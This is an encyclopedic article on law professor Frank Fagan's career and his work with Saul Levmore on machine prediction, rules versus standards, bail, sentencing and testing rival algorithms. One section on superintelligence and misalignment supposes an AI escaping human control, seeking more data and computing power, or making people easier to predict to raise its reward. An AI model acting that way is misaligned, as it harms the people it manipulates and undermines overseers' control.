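# Frank Fagan: Career and Work on Law, Prediction and Artificial Intelligence

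## Fagan's training, career and work with Saul Levmore

Frank Fagan is a professor of law at South Texas College of Law Houston who uses economics and data science to study legal questions. He has written on contracts, corporate law, the timing of legislation and artificial intelligence, several times with Saul Levmore of the University of Chicago Law School. In much of this work, he considers how much legal work a legal system can hand over to computation and how much it should keep for human judgment. He has built statistical models of case law and has also argued about their limits.

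### Education and posts

Fagan received a bachelor's degree in computers from Grove City College in 1999. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), he was an analyst at JP Morgan Securities in 1999 and 2000 and a principal of Commerce Street Capital from 2001 to 2004. South Texas College of Law Houston's profile page, *Frank Fagan*, adds that he founded a merchant banking firm (broadly, one that puts its own money into companies) at some point after JP Morgan. This may be Commerce Street Capital, but the profile doesn't name the firm.

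Fagan's biographies list different graduate degrees. The European Master in Law and Economics (2005) and the European Doctorate in Law and Economics (2011) are joint programmes, in which more than one university confers a degree for the same course. Fagan's 2024 CV therefore lists two master's degrees and two doctorates, one of each from the law school of Erasmus University Rotterdam and one of each from the economics department of the University of Bologna. The Houston profile lists only the Rotterdam degrees. An older CV, from Fagan's years in France, lists the law half of the 2005 master's as an LL.M. from Hamburg, where the 2024 CV has an M.A. from Rotterdam. Fagan's last degree was a J.D. from the University of Pittsburgh in 2013, where Fagan was editor-in-chief of the law review.

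He then practised at the U.S. Department of Labor, as an attorney from 2013 to 2015 and as a legal advisor from 2016 to 2018. He began teaching during the second job, lecturing on legislation and statutory interpretation at the University of South Australia in 2016 and 2017. In 2017 he became an associate professor at EDHEC Business School in France, where he taught contracts and law and economics. He moved to South Texas College of Law Houston in the fall of 2022 as an associate professor, an appointment the school announced in *STCL Houston Adds New Professors to Law School Faculty for Fall 2022*, and has taught corporations and corporate finance there. He was still an associate professor in his August 2024 CV, but a September 2025 biography, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Frank Fagan* (2025), gives his title as "professor of law", as the school's profile now does. He was probably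 promoted between those dates, although the school's faculty list still has the old title.

Fagan has co-edited *Research in Law & Economics*, a book series published by Emerald, since 2019. He and James Langenfeld have edited volumes on patent damages and antitrust (2021), privacy and artificial intelligence (2022) and digital markets (2023). Fagan has also run the AI Law Blawg, a blog that gathers new scholarship on AI and law, since 2021, and he became an associate editor of *Law, Ethics and Technology* in 2023.

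Fagan was scientific director of the EDHEC Augmented Law Institute from 2020 to 2022. EDHEC Business School's *EDHEC Augmented Law Institute* describes it as the school's centre for training and research where law meets management. The institute also offers online courses to practising lawyers. Its researchers study compliance programmes, legal risk, human rights and the role of lawyers inside companies. Most of its work is part of a programme called "Augmented Law, Lawyers and Lawyering". According to EDHEC Business School's *Research*, the programme's topics include how law and taxation can absorb artificial intelligence and big data, what risks follow, and how the change affects the practice and hiring of lawyers. Christophe Roquilly, a law professor and former dean of faculty, directs the institute. While scientific director, Fagan worked on projects including a computer analysis of all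 American case law on corporate agency, and he taught a course on artificial intelligence and law. He stayed on as a research associate after leaving for Houston, and EDHEC Business School's *Frank Fagan* lists him as an affiliate researcher.

### From expiring statutes to machine reading of case law

Fagan first studied temporary legislation, statutes that lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews them. In 2013 he published a book, *Law and the Limits of Government: Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, and an article on the effects that remain after such a statute expires. He published another article in 2014, on temporary taxation as a re-election strategy. In 2015 Fagan and Fırat Bilgel published a study of sunset clauses, which set a statute's expiry date, in the 110th Congress.

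By then he was also working with large collections of text. He used this approach in a 2015 article on successor liability, which determines when a company that takes over another's business is also liable for the other company's debts, and published a long guide for other legal scholars in 2016. Fagan has also written about social media, including articles on systemic regulation (2018) and on content moderation and the legal immunity of platforms (2020).

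Fagan's *Waiving Good Faith* (2020) applies the method at full scale. American contract law generally requires each party to carry out a contract in good faith, but scholars have long disagreed about what that means. Robert Summers held that good faith is open-ended and works by excluding whatever the community regards as bad faith, a view known as the excluder thesis. Steven Burton proposed the narrower recapture thesis, under which a party breaches the duty by trying to take back an opportunity it gave up when it signed. In *Northwest, Inc. v. Ginsberg* (2014), a dispute over a terminated frequent-flyer membership, the U.S. Supreme Court associated Burton's view with states that let parties waive the duty, and Summers's with states that forbid waiver. Both scholars had argued from a few dozen cases they chose themselves, whereas Fagan wanted to know what judges do across the whole body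 of case law.

Fagan searched CourtListener, an archive of more than four million judicial opinions, for "contract" within ten words of "good faith". The search returned 20,987 opinions, the earliest from 1796. He drew a random sample of 2,000, removed punctuation, common words and rare terms, and joined neighbouring words into pairs, so that "class action" counts as a single term. He then ran a topic model on the sample, a program that finds groups of terms that tend to occur in the same documents and estimates how far each document belongs to each group, or topic. The user does not specify the topics in advance. Statistical checks suggested using 160 topics or more, but a model with 90 accounted for about 96 percent of the variation, and Fagan chose 90 to save computing time.

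If judges were applying Burton's thesis, "failure to perform" ought to turn up in the same topics as "reasonable expectations" or "opportunity". Fagan found no such topic. "Reasonable expectations" was among the leading terms of three topics, which together made up 6.6 percent of the sample by the model's estimate, and in two of the three it sat alongside "bad faith". "Opportunity" did not make any topic's list. "Bad faith" appeared in seven topics with a combined share of 8.8 percent, in settings as unlike each other as refused insurance claims, construction work and deceptive trade practices. That is a third more than 6.6 percent. (Fagan puts the difference at 25 percent, which is the gap measured from the larger figure.)

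The results were less clear when Fagan split the sample by state. Topics with "bad faith" among their top ten terms had a 5.5 percent share in 91 opinions from states that allow waiver and a 16.7 percent share in 224 opinions from states that forbid it. This gives the Supreme Court's distinction some support, although Fagan found that courts in waiver states also discuss bad faith, and rarely in Burton's vocabulary. Waiver was not a leading term in any of the topics for the waiver states, and Fagan cites an Illinois appellate court that in 2015 could not find any Illinois case upholding an express waiver.

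These results are weak evidence against Burton. Fagan concedes that judges may apply the recapture thesis without using its words, in which case a model of word counts would miss it. The waiver-state sample is also small, with 91 opinions spread over 40 topics, or a little more than two per topic. And Summers's thesis was hard to refute with this test. Fagan argues that if bad faith depends on circumstances, the model will find few repeated themes, so a low count for "bad faith" could also have been interpreted as support for Summers.

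Fagan concludes that the law should let more parties waive the duty. A duty tied to community norms changes as the norms change, so a company that signs a long contract today takes on an obligation whose future content nobody knows. Waiver lets it avoid that risk. One objection is that strong parties will impose waivers on weak ones. Fagan replies that an airline that mistreated its frequent flyers would lose them, that the Department of Transportation can punish unfair practices, and that there is little sign of abuse in the case law. The last point seems weak, because if almost nobody waives the duty now, the cases are little evidence of what would happen once waiver became common.

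### The collaboration with Levmore

Levmore is the William B. Graham Distinguished Service Professor at Chicago's law school. The two began publishing together on Fagan's original subject, the timing of laws, and their joint works run as follows:

- *The Timing of Lawmaking* (2017), an edited book that includes a joint chapter on "legislative sunrises" and carbon taxes
- "Semi-Confidential Settlements in Civil, Criminal, and Sexual Assault Cases" (2018)
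- "The End of Bargaining in the Digital Age" (2018)
- "The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Rules, Standards, and Judicial Discretion" (2019), on when law should rely on machine prediction
- "Competing Algorithms for Law" (2021), on testing rival algorithms in sentencing, admissions and employment
- "SPACs, PIPEs, and Common Investors" (2023), on shell companies that raise money from the public in order to buy a private business
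- *Research Handbook on Law and Time*, an edited book that was due in 2024

Both 2018 articles appeared in the *Cornell Law Review* and concern when law should force private parties to reveal the terms of a deal. In *The End of Bargaining in the Digital Age*, Levmore and Fagan argue against haggling. In the workshop draft of November 2017, they first object that negotiable prices waste effort, because every buyer has to find out what earlier buyers paid, although the seller already knows. Their more original point is that some people stay away because they expect to lose at haggling. Suppose a good costs a monopolist 5 to make. Five buyers who will haggle value it at 12, 10, 8, 7 and 6, and three others value it at 7 but refuse to haggle. At a uniform price of 7, the seller makes seven sales and a profit of 14. The seller would earn 18 by haggling each of the first five up to their limit,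 and so prefers to haggle, though the other three then go without a good they would have bought for more than it costs to make. The total gain to buyers and seller falls from 23 to 18.

Levmore and Fagan propose that sellers to consumers be required either to charge everyone the same price at a given time or to disclose what recent buyers paid. A car dealer, for instance, would have to show a customer the prices of the same model sold in the last thirty days, or only the last ten sales if there were more than ten. Levmore and Fagan would apply this rule to hospitals, law school scholarships and divorce lawyers, and perhaps to wages, since there is evidence that women are less inclined than men to negotiate pay. They would exempt markets where charging different prices funds something valuable, such as a new drug with high development costs. They mostly leave out dealings between businesses,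 where published prices might help sellers form a cartel. They also expect shopping software to push sellers toward openness without any new law. Their case depends heavily on how many discouraged buyers there are, which the draft does not estimate. They accept that where such buyers are few, haggling could be the better system.

The settlement article takes nearly the opposite position on disclosing sums of money. In *Semi-confidential Settlements in Civil, Criminal, and Sexual Assault Cases*, Levmore and Fagan argue that a common objection to secret settlements is often wrong or overstated. The objection, which underlies the "sunshine" laws restricting such settlements in some American states, is that a wrongdoer should not be able to buy one victim's silence at the expense of others. Suppose a manufacturer expects ten more claims of $100,000 each if a defect becomes public. A plaintiff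 who realises this can demand far more than $100,000 to keep quiet, so the manufacturer pays heavily for the defect without ten more lawsuits. The reasoning works only if the plaintiff can judge how exposed the defendant is. It also applies poorly to most criminal cases, where the defendant is paying to stay out of prison, and is problematic in sexual assault cases, where a victim may settle too quickly to protect her privacy. For some settings Levmore and Fagan therefore favour semi-confidentiality, in which the parties disclose what the case was about but not the amount paid. They argue that the right degree of secrecy depends on how much the parties value privacy, how likely it is that the wrong belongs to a pattern the plaintiff cannot see, and how accurate a trial would have been. They would permit private settlement even of some criminal cases, but would steer some sexual assault victims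 away from full confidentiality.

### Concepts behind the work on artificial intelligence

From 2019 the joint articles turn to machine prediction, using a few ideas from law and statistics. The legal idea is the distinction between rules and standards. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule in advance, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably, gets its content case by case. Someone who drives at 50 through thick fog obeys the speed limit but may still be driving unreasonably. In *Waiving Good Faith*, Fagan describes a standard as a large stock of potential future rules, because each new set of facts can suggest a new account of what the duty requires.

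Machine learning means having a computer build a predictive model by finding patterns in data, instead of writing out the criteria by hand. Rauterberg and Talley (2016), in *A Machine Learning Classifier for Corporate Opportunity Waivers*, used it to collect clauses in which companies relax the duty of directors and managers not to take business opportunities for themselves. People labelled a sample of corporate filings, and a program trained on those labels classified filings that nobody had labelled.

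Such a program can overfit, which means that it captures chance patterns in past data and predicts new cases badly. For example, if a model is built from 200 old eviction cases in which, by chance, all four tenants whose surnames began with Q won, a model that fits those records too closely will overestimate the next such tenant's chance of winning. The risk grows with the number of facts recorded about each case, because each added fact could match the outcomes by coincidence.

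The usual protection is to withhold some data and use it only to test the model. In the good faith article, Fagan describes one way to choose the number of topics in a collection of judicial opinions, which is to build several models on part of the collection and see which best fits the word counts in the rest. If splitting "family law" into domestic and international custody disputes improves the model's fit to opinions it has never processed, the split is probably real. But an analyst who tries many versions on the same test opinions and keeps the best one has, in effect, used those opinions to build the model, and needs unused data for a clean test. Fagan and Levmore call the place to keep such data a "lockbox".

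## When law should rely on machine prediction and when on human judgment

Lawmakers choose between rules, which can produce bad results in cases they didn't foresee, and standards, which leave people unsure what they must do. Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict that technology will remove the need for this choice. A legislature would set a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, one for every situation, which Casey and Niblett call micro-directives. If the goal were to balance road safety against delay, for example, each driver would receive a speed limit for that stretch of road in that weather. Drivers would know exactly how fast they could go, and the limit would still adjust to conditions such as fog.

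*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Rules, Standards, and Judicial Discretion* (Fagan and Levmore 2019) seeks to correct the view that artificial intelligence will move law away from standards and toward finely tuned rules. Many people expect this shift because, to a driver, a micro-directive is a very specific rule.

### The argument for keeping standards

Fagan and Levmore partly accept the prediction, expecting rules to prevail where measurement is straightforward and forecasts are accurate. But they argue that machine learning, because it finds regularities in past cases, does well only while new cases resemble old ones. In law they often don't, because new variables keep appearing, such as a drug treatment that didn't exist when the state collected its data. A finely tuned rule built on the old data will keep giving precise answers that no longer fit, while a looser standard lets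 the judge consider the new fact the first time it comes up.

Even if nothing changes, the data may omit a variable that affects the outcome, or the model may overfit. Very detailed rules are especially prone to overfitting because each branch is based on few past cases. The data may also contain a reversal paradox, in which a pattern changes direction when the cases are split into groups. Where such problems are likely, Fagan and Levmore would have the law rely less on machines and fall back on standards. They would still use AI, and they argue that a human working with it can do better than AI alone. They compare the human's role to that of a judge who overrules an outmoded precedent.

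Novelty hurts judges too, since they also learned from the past, so this reasoning is incomplete unless novelty hurts them less than it hurts the machine. The best reason to think it might is that people reason about causes. A judge can work out that a burglar who has lost the use of both legs is less likely to climb through windows, even without data on such burglars. How often judges use this ability well is an empirical question.

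John McGinnis, another law professor, also expects standards to gain ground, but he attributes this to good prediction, whereas Fagan and Levmore see standards prevailing where prediction is poor. In Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, McGinnis summarises *Law's Algorithm*, an article he wrote with Steve Wasick. The main drawback of a standard is that people can't be sure how a court will apply it. McGinnis and Wasick argue that better legal search and prediction reduce that uncertainty, making standards easier to live under.

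Both accounts can be true because they concern different forecasts. A lawyer may be able to predict very well how courts will apply "reasonable care" even if nobody can predict accidents. But in a field that changes quickly, past decisions are also a poor guide to the next one. The benefit McGinnis describes is therefore likely to be smallest in the fields where Fagan and Levmore most want standards.

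### A reversal paradox in bail supervision

Suppose a court releases 2,000 defendants before trial and puts half of them under supervision. Some then fail by missing a hearing or committing a crime. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Defendants | Failures with supervision | Failures without supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 5 of 100 (5%) | 72 of 900 (8%) |
| High-risk | 270 of 900 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
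| All | 275 of 1,000 (27.5%) | 112 of 1,000 (11.2%) |

Supervised defendants fail less often than unsupervised defendants within each risk group but far more often overall, because the court mostly supervises high-risk people. They make up 900 of the 1,000 supervised defendants and only 100 of the unsupervised ones. If supervised and unsupervised defendants were each half low-risk and half high-risk, the failure rates would be 17.5 percent with supervision and 24 percent without.

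Supervised defendants do fail more often under the court's present practice, so a model that predicts this would be accurate. Using it only to forecast failures would cause no harm here, but the court would cause harm if it treated the forecast as advice and stopped supervising people.

Recording each defendant's risk group solves the problem in this example. In a real court, a variable that nobody recorded might reverse the result again. Splitting the data isn't always right, either. Suppose the two groups were people who found work after release and people who didn't, and supervision helped people find work. Comparing outcomes within each group would then hide part of the benefit. Someone has to decide which comparison to trust, and that requires a theory of what causes what, which can't be derived from the counts alone.

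### Bail, sentencing and corporate law

Fagan and Levmore apply their argument to bail, where the best-known comparison of a machine with judges seems to contradict them. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on past bail cases and simulated what would have happened if courts had followed it. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports their estimates that the model could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime. They also estimated that racial disparities would fall.

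Any such simulation has to deal with missing outcomes, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers partly solve this by comparing judges. Lenient judges release some defendants whom the algorithm rates as high-risk, and researchers can check the rating against how those defendants behave. Fagan (2022) points out in *The Un-Modeled World* that this method fails when no judge ever releases a certain kind of defendant. If judges jailed every defendant of above-average height, for example, no amount of data would show how tall defendants behave on release.

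Even with that limit, the bail results count against the 2019 article's broadest claim, that machines are unlikely to beat people at legal decisions because the law seldom has very large data sets. Fagan and Levmore have since acknowledged the study but object that its judges didn't have the past data that the algorithm had. That is a fair criticism of the comparison, though judges deciding real bail cases usually don't have such data either. A better defence is that bail suits machines unusually well, because outcomes arrive quickly, leaving the world little time to change, and the data sets can be large. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation drew on 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions for its pretrial risk tool. By Fagan and Levmore's own test, parts of bail law may therefore be suited to rules.

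Their hope for human judgment also depends on judges noticing what a model misses. The evidence that they do is mixed at best. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* finds that simple decision trees with a handful of cues accurately reproduce judges' bail decisions. If judges mostly apply a short checklist, a standard leads to less individual attention than it is meant to. Economists who studied bail judges overriding an algorithm found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of them chose no better than at random. The other 10 percent beat it on both accuracy and fairness, seemingly because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking events.

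This partly confirms the 2019 argument, since a human who knows about an omitted variable can improve on a machine. But it also suggests that a general power to overrule the machine would make most judges' decisions worse. A court might do better to allow an override only where the judge can name a relevant fact that the model didn't have. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* adds that a court using a mixed system may find it hard to change course once it has built its procedures around one piece of software. Fagan and Levmore assume that it can change course when they draw their comparison with overruling a precedent.

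Their argument fits sentencing better than bail. A judge who imposes a six-year sentence has to predict how someone will behave six years later, when conditions may have changed, and the samples are smaller. Of the people released from Wisconsin prisons in 2011, 2,379 reoffended within three years. Fagan compares this with a 2016 textbook's rule of thumb that a deep learning system needs about 5,000 labelled examples per category to approach human ability. The comparison is a little unfair, because many risk tools are simpler models that need less data. Florida's pretrial tool, for example, was built on 1,757 cases. The delay in measuring reoffending seems a more serious problem. If it takes three years, a model can't reflect a change in conditions until at least some of those years have passed.

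The 2019 article also extends the argument to familiar rules of corporate and contract law. As a made-up illustration, suppose a model studies decades of disputes over directors who take their company's business opportunities, and produces a precise rule that directors of oil companies may keep any opportunity outside oil and gas. Oil companies then discover that they can profitably extract lithium from the brine in their wells. The rule lets a director take the best lithium leases, while a court applying a looser duty of loyalty could ask whether the company would have wanted them. The looser duty leaves honest directors uncertain about what they may keep, but companies that dislike this can sign waivers like those Rauterberg and Talley collected, so the law can offer a standard without forcing it on everyone.

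### The un-modeled world

Fagan's 2022 essay turns these points about particular legal fields into a general claim about what machines can learn. He takes his framework from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who set two conditions for learning. The first, learnable regularity, is that the data contain a pattern the learner can detect. The second, contextual invariance, is that the cases the learner is later applied to come from the same source as the cases it learned from. A model of how people behave in Wisconsin may fail the second condition in Florida, or in Wisconsin ten years later.

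The game of go meets both conditions, because the board and the rules stay fixed. Fagan imagines that Ke Jie, a leading human player, changes the rules so that pieces can be captured only at the edges of the board. Ke would then easily beat AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's go program, until it had retrained. Given the new rules, the program could retrain quickly by playing itself millions of times. A court can't simulate changed conditions this way and has to wait for people to live under them, so faster computers wouldn't help it much.

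Fagan derives three limits on machine learning in law. One is small samples, including missing data on outcomes that courts prevented. Another is that people respond to the rules. If Wisconsin builds a dam to protect 2,000 families from floods, more may move in behind it, so that it ends up protecting 2,200. Similarly, defendants who learn that a bail model rewards steady employment may arrange to look employed. The last limit is innovation, which changes both the patterns and their context. Fagan gives the example of a model that has learned that larger prison yards reduce violence. If a pandemic already leads prisoners to keep their distance, larger yards may do little.

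Fagan thinks adding variables doesn't fix the model. COMPAS, the risk score at issue in *State v. Loomis*, uses 137 of them. If each were a yes-or-no question, there would be about 1.74 × 10^41 possible combinations of answers, and one more question would double the number. That count is correct, but a model doesn't have to estimate the risk of every combination separately. It can assume that each factor adds a fixed amount to the risk, and then it has to estimate only about as many numbers as there are factors. Fagan accepts that data scientists routinely narrow the possibilities in such ways, but he argues that they need a theory to do it and that the theory may go out of date.

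The essay doesn't oppose machine learning. Fagan expects it to take over legal fields that are more or less closed, and to keep updating elsewhere. People would decide each new kind of problem while data are scarce, then pass it to machines as it becomes settled. He presents this as an answer to philosophers such as Martin Heidegger and Jürgen Habermas, who feared that technical reasoning would crowd out human meaning and debate. He argues that machines will never take over all of law because people keep inventing things.

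Fagan's evidence for endless novelty is weaker than the rest of his evidence. He cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to show that some events can't be predicted from any input, but we can't infer from uncertainty about particles how predictable tenants or parolees are. The larger problem is that he mostly argues against perfect prediction in the essay, and a legal system doesn't need perfect prediction. Fagan says it may be wise to cede some lawmaking to a machine that does it better than a human, and an imperfect machine could do so in many fields.

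### Superintelligence and misalignment

Fagan applies the same reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wrote in 2022 that it would be "nothing more than an enhancement" of present skills, with faster calculation, fewer errors and wider expertise. He saw no sign that perfect prediction or "radical learning" was coming.

AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. This doesn't damage Fagan's claim about prediction, because he expected machines to excel in closed fields, and mathematics, like go, has fixed rules and lets a computer check each step of a proof. The word "enhancement" is harder to defend. To prove something that generations of mathematicians couldn't, a system has to find a new argument, which looks a lot like the innovation that Fagan credits to people. One could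 still call it faster calculation, but that description would then fit much of human discovery too.

If machines also innovate, the world will probably change faster and models of it will go out of date sooner, as Fagan would predict. His conclusion that humans will remain central doesn't follow so easily, because another machine might deal with the new situation.

The essay also briefly discusses misalignment, the danger that an AI pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Fagan is responding to a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, two writers on AI risk. He reads them as worrying about a system that stubbornly seeks rewards. He notes that an AI rewarded for accurate prediction can never collect its full reward, because perfect prediction is impossible. He grants that people could still lose control of such an AI, but thinks they should worry more about what an AI is rewarded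 for than about its computing ability. He thinks an AI rewarded for unexpected discoveries would probably be far more dangerous than one rewarded for accurate prediction.

The emphasis on rewards is reasonable, but the example of prediction is not very reassuring. A system that can always earn a bit more by predicting better always has a reason to seek more data and computing power. It could also improve its score by making people easier to predict. Fagan comes close to this point when he explains that machines predict more precisely if someone holds the environment around them constant. Ability also matters, because a badly chosen reward does more damage in a more capable system. Fagan left the subject to future work.

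### Language models and the problem of small data

When Fagan and Levmore wrote in 2019 that law has too little data, they meant too little for models that learn one task from past cases with known outcomes. A large language model has already learned from an enormous body of text, much of it about law, so it can answer a question about an unusual contract without a training set of similar contracts. Small data sets are therefore no longer a strong reason to expect machines to do worse than people at reading legal materials and applying them to facts. They remain a problem for predicting whether a given person will reoffend, because judicial opinions, however many there are, don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released.

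Experiments with AI as a judge deal with the first kind of work. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court. The model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while the human judges had done the reverse. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to decide more like the judges, but failed. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may respond to such prompts.

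It is hard to say whether the model or the judges did better, because there is no agreed outcome to measure. In bail cases, one can at least count the crimes committed by released defendants. People who think judges should apply the law as written will prefer the model, while those who think sympathy is often a sign of a relevant fact the law has overlooked will prefer the judges. The second view is close to Fagan and Levmore's reason for wanting discretion.

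*JusticeAxis* (2026), a benchmark for legal judgment, tries to get around this by scoring models against three reference answers written by lawyers. It places each decision on a scale from rigid rule application to discretion without legal grounding. Models of different sizes fail in different ways, and adding a system that maps the elements of a legal claim and draws on verified experience closes part of the gap. The test measures agreement with lawyers, so it can't show whether a model judges better than they do. Still, *JusticeAxis* treats rigidity as a fault that engineers can reduce, while the 2019 argument tends to treat it as inherent to machines.

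This matters for Fagan and Levmore because they pair machines with rules and humans with standards. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) questions that pairing. It argues that a standard such as "invest as a fiduciary to me" takes more work than a rule to teach a machine but less work to use, because it covers situations that nobody listed in advance. If a language model can apply a standard competently, a changing world may still be a good reason to prefer standards over rules, but it would no longer be enough of a reason to prefer a human judge.

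### Objections that don't depend on accuracy

Fagan and Levmore would keep humans in the system mainly because machines make mistakes, so their case for human judgment weakens as machines improve. Other scholars would keep humans involved even if machines improved. Frank Pasquale accepts that automation can make legal work more efficient where both the law and the facts are clear. But in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* he argues that writing law as computer code is an attempt to eliminate ambiguity and flexibility, which legal language often needs. Attempts to replace all standards with rules have failed, and he expects most attempts to rewrite legal rules as code to fail too. Language models weaken the part of this objection that concerns code, since they work in ordinary language.

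In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) argue that AI will encourage a shift in what people want from courts, from "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, toward "codified justice", by offering efficiency and at least an appearance of impartiality. If they are right, lawmakers may gradually adopt rules even in fields where Fagan and Levmore's analysis favours standards, because the public will have come to value consistency more.

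Scholars also dispute whether a person has a right to a human decision or only to the better decision. Cox (2026) describes the second position as a way to weaken most arguments for human judges, because if a good explanation or a fair hearing is what matters, a machine that provides more of it should be acceptable. She also doubts the standard argument for human judges based on explanation, because judges are sometimes unsure what they ought to do. Fagan and Levmore are closer to the second position, though they think the better decision will often come from a human and a machine together.

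The Center for Justice Innovation's *A Line in the Sand* (2025) calls for a moratorium on using AI to decide between detention and release in bail cases. It would still let AI summarise case notes and suggest services to defendants, with people overseeing the sensitive decisions. Fagan and Levmore, by contrast, would let the machine make the prediction and have a human correct it. The moratorium would leave decisions about a person's liberty to people, but courts would give up whatever gains in Kleinberg's simulation are real.

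## Testing rival algorithms in sentencing, admissions and hiring

In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court decided how far a judge may use an algorithm's forecast when sentencing a defendant. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

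Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, treats the tool as a trade secret and doesn't disclose how it weighs each factor. Loomis argued that this denied him due process, because he couldn't check the accuracy of information that the judge had used against him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers printed in his report, such as his number of past arrests, and argue that the scores were wrong. That let him correct a false input but not dispute the weight the company gave it.

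The court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that include the scores must carry written warnings, for example that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without the scores. It is a little hard to see what a score adds to a sentence that the judge must justify without it, although the court also approved using scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison and to set conditions of supervision.

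Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the ruling but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The justices had asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and received few answers, and they had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe. COMPAS is moderately accurate. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) uses the scores of about 11,000 people in Broward County, Florida. Given two people picked at random, one whom police rearrested within two years and one whom they didn't, a model built on the scores gives the rearrested person the higher risk about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

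### The clever argument

Fagan and Levmore begin "Competing Algorithms for Law" (2021) by imagining a defendant who was sentenced with an algorithm but can't inspect it. The defendant asks the court for all the data behind the algorithm in order to build a better one, and argues that the court should use the new one if it predicts more accurately and also suggests a shorter sentence. Fagan and Levmore call this the "clever argument". They found it attractive at first, and they expect judges to as well.

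They object that the defendant moves second. He knows his own traits and, given all the data, can search for the ones he shares with people who stayed out of trouble. He can also commission several algorithms and show the court only the one that suits him, much as a defendant can shop for a favourable psychiatric report. Fagan and Levmore call this retrofitting, because he sees the data and then adds variables to favour himself. An algorithm built this way is likely to overfit.

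A defendant can easily find irrelevant traits that seem to predict less reoffending. Suppose he tests 200 traits that have nothing to do with crime, such as the number of letters in his street name, and keeps any that seem to lower reoffending by a margin that chance alone would produce only 5 percent of the time. About 10 will pass. If he must then test those 10 on data he has never seen, each again has a 5 percent chance of passing, so on average only 0.5 will survive. But if he has all the data from the start, he can keep all 10 because no unseen data remain for a second test.

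With an average of 0.5 traits passing both tests, the chance that at least one passes both is about 39 percent if the traits are unrelated to one another. Withholding data makes retrofitting much harder but doesn't rule it out.

Many data scientists would refuse to give the defendant any data. Fagan and Levmore think this is unrealistic in American courts, where each side expects to attack the other's evidence, so they look for a procedure that lets the defendant compete but gives him little chance to retrofit.

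### Competing on withheld data

In the simplest version, the state divides its records in two. It gives one part to a firm, which builds an algorithm, and keeps the other in the lockbox. The defendant gets the same part as the firm, and his algorithm has to beat the state's on the lockbox data.

A court might insist on showing the defendant the lockbox data too, perhaps to make up for the firm's secrecy. The state can then divide the records in three. The firm builds its algorithm on one part, and the state tests it on another. The defendant builds his own algorithm from both parts, and the two algorithms compete on the third, which neither side has seen. The defendant still has some advantage because he has more data to build from.

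A rule based on a rare trait can pass either version of the test. Suppose the defendant copies the state's algorithm and adds a rule that people with his unusual knee injury are low-risk. If nobody in the lockbox has that injury, the two algorithms make identical predictions there and tie. Fagan and Levmore would therefore disallow variables that don't improve prediction, unless the defendant has a plausible theory of why they matter.

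Fagan and Levmore would also require a state that wants to use an algorithm in court to hold a contest among several firms and use whichever algorithm does best on withheld data. The state could not hire three firms and present only the harshest forecast. More ambitiously, it could publish part of its data and offer a prize for the algorithm that performs best on the rest, as in the data science competitions on the website Kaggle. The defendant could enter, fund his own prize, or publicise his traits in the hope that a law school clinic would try them out. Fagan and Levmore doubt that this would change his forecast much, but it would spare a poor defendant the cost of hiring a statistician.

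### Untested variables and later defendants

Even after a contest, a judge could depart from the winning algorithm. Fagan and Levmore give the example of a 63-year-old who badly injured a knee in prison. The records may contain too few such people for any test, but a judge can work out why the injury matters. Fagan and Levmore would also let a judge consider church attendance or caring for one's children, since either might plausibly keep someone out of trouble, but not the number of symbols in a street address. The court could instead tell the state to rebuild its algorithm with the new variable or explain why it lacks the data. Fagan and Levmore like much about this option but expect courts to leave the matter to the judge.

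Requiring a plausible theory rules out little, because people are good at inventing theories. For sentencing, Fagan and Levmore would let a court accept even a theory that the defendant thought up after finding the pattern, but for hiring they prefer theories that people developed before seeing the evidence. The stricter position seems right for sentencing too. It would still allow the argument about the knee, which doesn't depend on finding a pattern in the data.

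If a defendant's algorithm wins, Fagan and Levmore think the state should use it until another one beats it. If the state has since introduced ankle monitors, the next defendant may argue that the old records are out of date. The state will want to keep using its lockbox of test data, so it will probably reply that little has changed. Fagan and Levmore would have the state replace the data once enough new cases accumulate, but not for every defendant. They are wary of recalculating old sentences, because revising them consistently would mean lengthening some.

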